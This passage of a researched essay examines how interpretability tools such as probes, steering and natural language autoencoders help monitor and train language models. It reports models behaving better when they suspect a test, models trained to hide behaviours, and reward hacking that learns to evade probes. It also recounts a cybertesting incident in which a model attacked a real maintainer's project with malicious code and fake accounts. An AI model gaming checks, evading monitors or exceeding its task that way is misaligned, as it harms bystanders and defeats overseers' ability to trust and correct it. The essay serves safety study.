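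Written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, is useful only if the model writes down what matters. Lindsey points to Claude Mythos 5.2's skill at silent reasoning and to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither result means that written reasoning is useless, and AISI relied on it heavily, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that their newer models reveal less of their reasoning in writing.

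### Probes and false alarms

The way to read a model's internal states that takes the least compute is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The model has already computed these, so a simple probe only has to take a weighted sum of them. If a layer has 10,000 activations and the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, the probe adds about one ten-millionth to the computation.

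Someone has to choose the score at which a probe raises an alarm. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a study of models that cheat on their training tasks, set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 5% of harmless examples. That rate is workable in an experiment but not in a service with millions of users. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the probe catches 90% of those, then out of a million conversations it flags 900 harmful ones and 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

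A probe like this can still be a good first filter. In the example, a language model that reads only the flagged conversations reads about 5% as much as one that reads them all. It can also consider context, which a probe may handle badly. But it never sees the 100 harmful conversations that the probe missed.

### Suppressing a model's suspicion

A probe can find signs that a model represents its situation as a possible test, but it can't show whether this changes the model's behavior. Steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern in the model's activations while it runs, can help determine whether it does.

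Anthropic examined the model's internal states in its safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The model had often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. Researchers found patterns in its activations associated with this suspicion, suppressed them, and ran the scenarios again. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios, so the suspicion had probably accounted for part of its good behaviour. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about Google DeepMind's change of strategy, cites this audit as an influential example of how interpretability can help with safety.

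Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic made such a pattern for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6:

1. Give the model a prompt stating that it is undergoing a test, and record its activations.
2. Do the same with a matching prompt that leaves this out.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference, *v*, is a rough pattern for "this is a test".
4. While the model works through a safety scenario, replace its activations *h* with *h* − *sv*, where *s* sets the strength.

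A large push makes the model incoherent, so the team generally kept the push to a tenth of the typical size of the activations in the model's middle layer. Even a small push may change more than the model's suspicion that it is being tested, for instance by making the model less careful in general. Researchers can check for this by pushing equally hard in a random direction, but that would not reveal whether the model's patterns for "this is a test" and "be careful" overlap.

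### Translating activations into text

Probes and steering require researchers to know what they are looking for. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in ordinary words without being given a question.

An NLA consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token and writes a short text about them. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to produce the original activations. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction *ĥ* close to the original *h*, by minimising the squared distance

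‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

To reconstruct the activations well, the second copy needs a text with a lot of information about them. The team reports the share of variation that the reconstruction captures:

share = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.50 and the average squared error is 0.15, the share of variance explained is 70%.

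Training happens in two stages. At first the verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never received activations as input, so the team had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many fragments of text. The team then trained the verbalizer to write each summary from the activations at the end of the fragment, and the reconstructor to produce those activations from the summary. This gave a share of about 30 to 40%. In the second stage, the verbalizer wrote several descriptions, and reinforcement learning favoured those from which the reconstructor could best recover the activations. The share rose to between 60 and 80%.

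This score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. But researchers could establish this only for claims about the text the model was given, because they have no known answers against which to check claims about what a model believes.

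### Evidence of hidden test awareness

To look for unspoken suspicion, the team took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had another model check the NLA descriptions for signs that it recognised a test. One such description was enough to count the whole transcript. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives these results:

| Transcripts | Showing test awareness |
|---|---|
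| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected anything.

The comparison with real conversations is essential because checking 50 descriptions gives many chances for a false alarm. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly indicating awareness, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would be wrongly counted as aware. In a separate set of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing tests.

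Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure in two further ways. Steering the model towards "this is a test" raised the measure on six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven sets they tried, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. These results make it likely that the method detects something real, but they don't show that 26% is the probability that the model believes it is in a test. In the blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than appeared in the model's written reasoning, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

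Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would be simpler, but the paper gives two reasons not to depend on this. A dishonest model might lie, and even an honest one might work out the answer only when asked. The paper acknowledges that probes might avoid both problems with far fewer resources.

### Do internal tools beat ordinary questioning?

NLAs did well in an auditing game in which an AI auditor had to find the motive behind a model's habits. Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed biases in the software that scores its answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned to expect higher scores for chocolate, and it hid this reason.

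Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, and those with other tools, including sparse autoencoders, succeeded less than 3% of the time. That is a large relative improvement, but most audits still failed. If runs were independent, ten audits with a 13% success rate would produce at least one correct answer about 75% of the time, but someone would have to recognise which report was right. NLAs mainly helped auditors connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not help them find significantly more of the habits.

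Auditors who could search the text from the model's first stage of training often found the answer almost immediately, and reading the model's activations with NLAs then gave them no benefit.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison two months before the NLA paper. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator could talk to each model and use different sets of tools, then submit up to ten guesses. With conversation alone, it found the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50%. These were black-box tools that used a second model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers.

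One of these tools, which needs no access to activations, had the model under test write the user's side of a conversation. A model trained to be excessively positive towards Anthropic's staff wrote messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic". When the investigator sent those messages back, the model became excessively positive, which exposed the hidden trigger.

Tools that use a model's internals had mixed results. The best was the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In one group of models, it raised the detection rate for hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88%. On other behaviours, its answers were often too vague to help. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators wasted good evidence by trying a useful tool a few times and then going back to conversation, or by following up false leads.

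AuditBench did not include NLAs, and its models had no strong reason to behave differently when tested, so its results may understate the value of internal tools. Even so, they are good evidence against assuming that examining a model's internals is always more informative than asking it better questions.

### Monitors in deployed systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used probes to detect people trying to misuse their models. At Google DeepMind, János Kramár and his colleagues found that probes which worked on short texts often failed on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over a text, 20 dangerous tokens with a score of 1 add 0.1 to the average for a text of 200 tokens, but only 0.001 for one of 20,000. Their design gives more weight to the highest scores. They also found that combining probes with a language model that reads the text gave good accuracy with little compute.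 Their research informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini.

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers described a system that combines probes with separate classifiers to block dangerous requests. It needed a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design and refused 0.05% of real traffic. These figures are for the whole system rather than the probes alone, and the refusal rate does not measure how many dangerous requests got through.

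Catching a model that misbehaves on its own initiative is harder, because developers have fewer real examples to learn from. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

One obstacle to using NLAs this way is the amount of text they must generate. If each description takes 300 tokens, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 3 million tokens. Describing only 50 of the tokens reduces this to 15,000, still more than the transcript itself. In May Anthropic considered the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, though it was trying to make it more efficient.

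### The cybertesting incident

In July 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to press that person to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

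The model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To test whether this was a reasonable mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person to the summary the model used to keep track of its work. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

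After about four additions, most of Mythos 5's responses described an attack as outside the task and harmful to a real person. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

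These central findings came from behaviour, direct questions and written reasoning. They required edited summaries and many repetitions, but did not require reading the model's activations. Lindsey lists Anthropic's own assessment of the incident among the investigations in which its interpretability team invested heavily, because such cases often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But the strongest public evidence about Mythos 5 is the gap between what it said and what it did, which was found without examining its internal states.

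That gap may arise because the model represents the maintainer as a real person during the attack but continues anyway, or because it makes that inference only when asked. Reading the model's activations during the attack might distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies. AISI suggests that alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but it would need details of the training to check.

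The incident also shows a limit of monitors that read a model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for its conclusion. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the misbehaviour because the model's reasoning justified it. A deception probe might also miss such misbehaviour if the model's activations represent the excuse as true.

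### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

Outsiders can read activations only if the developer gives them access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. One is Goodfire, a startup that makes interpretability tools.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI, under which Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra work on interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

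The other three assessors have more conventional tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

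NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Goodfire's independence is also a concern. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI was trying to explain its security breaches that summer. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition offer. Goodfire's assessment will be useful for control if OpenAI acts on it, but it gives the public a weaker check than a report written mainly for outsiders.

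### How much understanding the tools need

Steering requires a little more understanding than probing, because researchers predict what will happen when they change one pattern, but they don't need to know how the model came to classify a situation as a possible test. NLAs are themselves neural networks that nobody fully understands.

NLAs can nevertheless help researchers find mechanisms. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the team had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which might look like deception. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The team traced how individual features contributed to the output and found support for this explanation. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only as the model gave its answer,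 so the team concluded that it had not planned to deceive.

Another experiment tested an explanation by changing it. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. Odd answers became much more common. This meets the standard for mechanistic understanding on one narrow point. A similar edit to change a poem's planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

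Most of the improvement in control so far therefore comes from partial knowledge checked against measurements. Aircraft engineers used the Paris law in much the same way, but they could measure a crack directly, while nobody can independently measure what a model's internal states represent.

### Do the tools speed up development?

NLA descriptions do help developers, at least with debugging. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a foreign speaker long before it replied, so the team looked for faulty training data. It found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the answers. Correcting such an error improves control, but it also makes a better product, and finding it this way may save engineers weeks of searching.

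The startup Goodfire sells similar help. Ai2, an American research institute, says Goodfire used Ai2's open models to predict the effects of training, trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples, and test corrections that kept the wider capability gains. This resembles the third route Hobbhahn and Chan described in 2023, in which better tools reduce trial and error.

So far these examples concern faults in models that developers already knew how to build. None contributed to a new design, as work on induction heads did to H3. But developers who find faults faster can train the next model sooner, and Anthropic has released the NLA code and versions for several open models. The effect on the pace of development could become substantial as the tools improve, and the method can be used outside safety work. Using such tools during training raises further risks, including that training may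 make a model's faults harder for the tools to detect.

### The five questions

1. **Which came first?** Capable language models came before the tools for reading them. The control uses came before any full explanation of the models' behaviour.

2. **Would the gain have come anyway?** Much of it might have. Better black-box questioning beat the internal tools in AuditBench, and it produced the main findings about the cybertesting incident. Detecting suspicion that a model never mentions is harder without activations. NLAs themselves would have arrived at about the same time without Anthropic, because another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related method.

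3. **Did control need the mechanism?** It needed access to the model's internals more than an explanation of them. A probe can raise an alarm without one. Mechanisms were more useful for deciding what an alarm meant, as with the rigged calculator.

4. **Who had reason to use the finding?** AI companies wanted to prevent misuse, explain embarrassing incidents and fix faulty models. These aims overlap, which helps to explain why the companies paid for the research. Outside assessors wanted it for oversight but depended on the companies for access.

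5. **How long did it take?** Researchers were training probes on neural networks by 2016, and large companies were using them against misuse about ten years later. NLAs moved much faster. Anthropic used them in an audit before it published the method in May 2026, and by December it was running monitors based on tools of this general kind.

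## Using models' internal states in training

Developers usually have to fix a fault found in an audit by training the model further, and the model's internal states can also help with that training. A developer can reward answers that a probe rates highly, or use features to decide which data to train on. Some safety researchers hope this will make models easier to shape, while others fear it will make some of the best tools for checking models unreliable.

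### Rewards from a probe

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer a model produces. In mathematics and programming, a computer can easily score answers by comparing results or running the code. Scoring a long factual answer takes far more work, because somebody has to look up each claim.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, looked for a cheaper score in the model's own activations. Earlier research had found that a model's activations can track whether a claim is true even when the model cannot accurately say whether it is. The team used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, and about 20,000 questions from the Longfact++ dataset, which call for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers, looked them up on the web, and graded Gemma's attempts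 to repair false claims. The team used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations. One locates claims, one estimates how likely a claim is to be false, and the other two judge retractions and corrections.

Training then works as follows:

1. Gemma writes an answer, and the first two probes flag a doubtful claim.
2. In a separate conversation, Gemma decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
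3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes this response, and the matching probe scores it from the copy's activations.
4. The copy also judges in writing whether the response is legible and on topic.
5. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high rewards more likely.

The reward is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

A correction that the probe scores at 0.9 earns no reward if its legibility is zero. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the team also pushed Gemma towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions.

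### A 58% reduction, in three parts

The complete system reduced hallucinations (false claims that the model presents as fact) by 58%. In this version, Gemma wrote 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and the probes helped to choose the best. For every 100 false claims by the original model, the reduction breaks down like this:

| Source of the reduction | False claims removed |
|---|---|
| Training made Gemma's own answers more accurate | 10 |
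| Gemma made fewer errors after its corrections appeared earlier in the answer | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions dealt with false claims directly | 13 |

Only the first 10 percentage points of the reduction remain if a developer ships the trained model without the probes. The other 48 require the probes to keep running while the model writes. Before any reinforcement learning, Gemma already achieved a reduction of roughly 30% with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted. The probes also missed 44% of the trained model's false claims. Of those they caught, Gemma corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

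The saving in cost was larger. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. Asking Gemma to grade its own responses in writing would also have been cheap, but when each method chose among 256 responses, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently held information about response quality that was missing from its written grades.

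General ability hardly changed. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by one point or less, and the tenth, a broad knowledge test called MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemma's answers still contained about 63 checkable claims on average, so it had not simply become vaguer. One weakness is that Gemini both labelled the training examples and graded the final results, so any consistent mistake would affect both. The team checked samples by hand to guard against this.

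Fewer hallucinations are a capability gain under the definitions used here, because a model that gets more facts right can do more for its users. The retractions are a control gain, because they show readers which claims not to trust. The cheap reward may matter more than either. Prasad and colleagues next want to apply it to flattery and needlessly long code, and it could work for any quality that a probe can measure, including ones with no bearing on safety. It reduces the expense that has limited reinforcement learning outside mathematics and programming.

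### Intentional design

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* presents the hallucination work as an early example of a larger programme. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. Goodfire wants to see what each training example would teach the model and choose which lessons to keep.

Suppose the training data include correct solutions to sums, written in the voice of a pirate. Training on them improves the model's arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire gives each feature a score:

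score = average over the text of *a* (*d* · *g*)

Here *a* is how active the feature is at a given token, *d* is the feature's pattern, and *g* is the gradient, which shows how small changes in the activations would affect the training error. Training on this text would most affect the features with large scores. In the example, some of these concern arithmetic and others concern pirates.

Deleting the pirate part of each update eventually fails, because pirate talk still improves the model's score on the training data and training produces it in another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods where a workaround would not improve the score, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that works out how to change the weights).

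Goodfire expects two main benefits. Models could learn more from each example, because a person could give feedback in ordinary language instead of a single score. Developers could also give a language model a set of written principles and have it monitor what each example teaches and reject unwanted lessons. The first benefit would mostly improve capability and the second control, and both would need the same tools. Goodfire acknowledges that its current techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours.

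It also describes several safeguards:

- **A frozen copy.** Reward probes run on an unchanging copy of the model, as in the hallucination experiment.
- **Separate tools for training and testing.** Developers might use cheap tools such as sparse autoencoders during training and keep slower ones, such as activation oracles, for the final audit.
- **Tests before use at the frontier.** Goodfire says its proposed solutions would need extensive testing before anyone allowed them near the training of a leading model.
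- **Limits on its aims.** The company says it is not trying to build a general superintelligence or AI that improves itself.

Goodfire concedes that the ways of keeping an independent check are still hypothetical. Separate tools might also fail together if they rely on the same assumption about how models store concepts. The safeguards are the company's own policy, and it could change them. Private biotechnology companies in the 1970s could similarly choose whether to follow the NIH guidelines.

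### Persona vectors

One of the methods that influenced Goodfire uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Researchers find one by subtraction, as Anthropic did for its "this is a test" pattern, and can do so automatically from a description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers can watch for the vector while a model runs, or steer against it to suppress the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors also predict how training on a narrow task will change a model's character. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, because it shifts the model along an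 existing "evil" direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these directions appear early, and that vectors taken from early versions of a model could still steer the finished one.

A method called preventative steering uses the vectors during training. If the data contain flattery, the developer adds the sycophancy vector to the model's activations as it trains. The vector already makes the model flatter people, so training pushes its weights less in that direction. The developer then removes the vector, ideally leaving a model that has learned everything in the data except the flattery.

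Researchers had recommended the method partly because it preserved scores on MMLU. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested its other effects in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained three models on data full of either sycophancy or hallucination, which made the models show the trait in 89 to 100% of cases, then repeated the training with vectors of increasing strength. The table gives results at full strength. The last two columns show how often the models trained on hallucination complied with harmful requests.

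| Model | Sycophancy remaining | Hallucination remaining | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

MMLU scores stayed within about two points, but the vector for hallucination reduced compliance with harmful requests much more than it reduced hallucination. This may be partly because the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and steering undid some of the damage. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, some of them bad. On Llama, harmful requests succeeded 11.9% of the time instead of 8.2%, although results on another safety test improved slightly. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the large ones show that a vector can have effects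 its label doesn't suggest.

### Predicting what data will teach

Knowing what a dataset will teach before training on it would be better still. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* with Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 pairs of answers, each made up of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Training makes answers like the preferred one more likely.

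The team, also largely from Goodfire, ran the answers through a model and used a sparse autoencoder to identify the features each one activated. It grouped related features and looked for where they appeared more in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Suppose that among requests for dangerous information disguised as fiction, features for compliance appear in 60% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, a gap of 40 points. If the gap in the rest of the data is 5 points, the 35-point difference suggests that these examples will teach the model to comply with such requests. The subtraction is needed because preferred answers are often longer and activate more features of every kind.

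To test its predictions, the team then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed, but for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, they explained 58%. Many of those kinds of prompt make up only about a thousandth of the data, too little to have a reliable effect.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes some unexpected effects of training on the Dolci dataset. Models became more useful in general but also more willing to answer harmful requests. The paper's method traced this willingness partly to stories used as cover for such requests. The trained model also offered more web links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented, and flattered people who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although a general test of sycophancy had shown almost no change.

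Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait:

- Remove the examples, or only the words, that teach it.
- Ask for the trait in the prompt during training, so the model need not adopt it as a general habit, and drop the request afterwards.
- Steer the model towards the trait during training, as with persona vectors.
- Subtract a feature's score *s* from the reward *r*, giving *r* − λ*s*, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

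As a test, Goodfire planted talk of goblins in 5% of the training examples, which led the model to mention goblins in about half its answers. All four methods greatly reduced this. On the real faults, Goodfire kept the general improvement from Dolci without the loss of safety, but it only partly reduced the invented links and could not fully remove the flattery about physics.

This is one of the better examples of interpretability improving control, because developers can find faults before any model has them, including faults they would never have thought to test for. It also helps them avoid failed training runs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), mostly at Zhejiang University, are among the other groups working on this problem. They average the activations that a dataset produces, add the result to the activations of a model that hasn't been trained on that dataset, and look for biases or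 unsafe behaviour in the model's answers.

### The case against training on a detector

If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by cheating in ways the probe does not detect. The probe detects less cheating in both cases, so its results no longer show which happened.

A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. A model cheats on 200 of 1,000 answers. The probe detects 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest answers. After training, the model cheats on 100 answers, but the probe now detects only 10% of them.

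| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheat | 200 | 100 |
| Answers the probe flags | 220 | 55 |
| Share of unflagged answers that cheat | 2.6% | 9.5% |

Alarms have fallen by three-quarters, but cheating has fallen by only half, and an answer that passes the check is now nearly four times as likely to be a cheat. De Havilland's tests on an overloaded Comet cabin gave similarly false reassurance.

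Critics worry most about training on internal states because, once training has shaped the activations to satisfy a detector, auditors may have no deeper evidence to consult. If a developer trains only on behaviour, auditors can still examine the model's written reasoning and then its activations.

Supporters of the research reply that nobody knows how often this happens. All training rewards some imperfect measure of what people want, and developers accept this risk when they train on behaviour. Interpretability includes many tools, and spoiling one probe may leave others intact. Some important properties, such as whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, may be easier to specify in terms of its internal states. Banning the experiments would leave these questions open.

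That is a good argument for experimenting on small models but a weaker one for using the methods on leading models, because a company under commercial pressure may adopt a useful technique before anyone has shown that it is safe. Some supporters also oppose repeatedly retraining the probe while the model trains, since this may eventually produce a model whose internal states no probe can read.

### What experiments have found

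*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) summarises several early results, which were mixed. In a 2024 study, penalising a model based on a probe's output reduced sycophancy. In a 2025 study, training with lie detectors led models either to be honest or to evade the detectors, depending on the details. Another study found that models learned to evade simple probes but not more elaborate ones that use attention.

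The newest experiments are less encouraging about such probes. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks where it could earn reward by cheating. They penalised cheating that a probe or a language-model judge detected, and ran each experiment ten times. In most runs with these simple penalties, the model was still cheating at the end, even though the probe used attention.

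The model first learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed. Later its internal states also changed, so the probe gave the same text a lower score than it would have using the original model's activations. This happened even though training used the probe only to assign penalties and never directly calculated how to change the activations to lower the probe's score.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its usefulness. The researchers simulated monitors that made errat random, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit regular mistakes but not random ones. At 90% accuracy, honest attempts earned an average reward of about 1.25, compared with 0.8 for cheating. Monitors designed using these findings reduced cheating in two other tasks, in some cases to its level before training.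 One of those tasks gave the model an incentive to invent facts in biographies.

The probes in the Gemma experiment may have survived because the reward depended on the frozen copy's activations, so Gemma could gain nothing by changing its own activations without changing its text. Gemma could still have learned to write text that scored well on the probes without being better, but Gemini's checks found real improvement. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. But the frozen copy may not explain why the results differed, because the experiments also used different models and tasks, and Prasad and colleagues rewarded good repairs while Wong, Engels and Nanda penalised cheating. Prasad and colleagues think evasion could appear with more training.

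Choosing data in advance carries less of this risk. A developer who removes bad examples before training does not reward the model for what a detector finds in its new answers, so the model has less opportunity to learn the detector's weaknesses.

### OpenAI and Goodfire

The strongest sign of commercial demand was OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire, a company that Anthropic had backed and that is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. The Information reported that the price could exceed $5 billion and that the talks took place while OpenAI's staff were trying to explain the security breaches of summer 2026.

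The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was especially interested in Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. In October, Cammarata published a long essay arguing that neural networks may be easier to understand than researchers had thought. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), one of his examples is a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cars and cats. He thinks it detects a V shape common to both, rather than mixing two unrelated concepts. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

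OpenAI was reportedly interested because it wanted to explain a failure, which is a matter of control. But it would also have acquired tools for training models more cheaply, and the talks do not show which it valued more. Control and capability may be hard to separate even in principle. Wong, Engels and Nanda note that cheating learned in training is one suggested cause of the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that could train a model not to cheat would have a safer model and a better product.

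Goodfire's other work is similarly mixed. It sells its data tools to model developers through its Silico platform. It also lists probes that detect personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten, along with research on Alzheimer's disease, genetic variants and new materials. Customers evidently have many reasons for wanting to know what is inside a model, and most have little to do with checking whether an advanced AI is trustworthy.

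### The five questions

1. **Which came first?** Capable models and reinforcement learning came before these methods. The methods came after researchers had found that activations track such things as truth and character traits, but without a full account of how models compute them.

2. **Would the gain have come anyway?** Gemini could have supplied the rewards for the hallucination work at about 90 times the cost, and prices for such checks may fall. Developers would also have found many faults in their data by testing finished models. Faults as narrow as flattery about physics might have gone unnoticed much longer.

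3. **Did control need the mechanism?** It needed access to internal states and enough understanding to predict the effect of a change in the data. The predictions for Dolci met that standard fairly well. Persona vectors met it only in part, since they changed refusals that nobody had aimed to change. Checks from outside, such as looking up facts on the web, were still necessary to show that the training had worked.

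4. **Who had reason to use the finding?** Developers wanted more accurate models, cheaper training and fewer embarrassing failures. Safety researchers wanted better ways to shape behaviour, but some of them also wanted to keep the same tools out of training. Goodfire's safeguards depend largely on its own judgement and that of its customers.

5. **How long did it take?** Researchers were using probes as training penalties by 2024, about eight years after they began training probes on neural networks. Persona vectors followed in 2025. Goodfire published its hallucination results in February 2026 and was offering its data tools to developers by June, five months before Wong, Engels and Nanda showed how easily simple penalties can fail.

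## What the eight cases show together, and what wider counts add

The answers to the five questions vary widely across cases. In the table, "main gain" means the gain in capability, except for metal fatigue and reading internal states, where control gained more.

| Case | Which came first? | Would the main gain have come anyway? | Did control need the mechanism? | Who had reason to use the finding? | How long did it take? |
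|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal detectors and the transistor | Detector, then theory, then transistor | First transistor about six months later; junction transistor unlikely without the theory | Yes, to predict chip life, but a different mechanism | Telephone company, armed forces | 16 years to the transistor, about 20 more to Black's equation |
| Steam engines | Engine, a century before the theory | Yes, until the 1840s | Hardly on the rivers, more by 1914 | Mine owners; later, salaried inspectors | About 70 years to Diesel's engine; 2 and 16 years from the boiler report to the two laws |
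| Recombinant DNA | Explanation, then technique | Much later without research on restriction | Only for the weakened bacterium | Biologists, drug companies, NIH | 21 years to cloned genes, 3 more to the rules |
| Metal fatigue | Aircraft, then a usable theory | In part, through fail-safe design | Yes, to set inspection intervals | Manufacturers, airlines, air forces, regulators | About 40 years to the Paris law, over 10 more to rules based on it |
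| Thalidomide | Drug, law and comeback, then explanation | Yes, though perhaps years later | Mostly not | Drug companies, FDA | 16 years to a drug designed around cereblon; safer drugs still a prospect |
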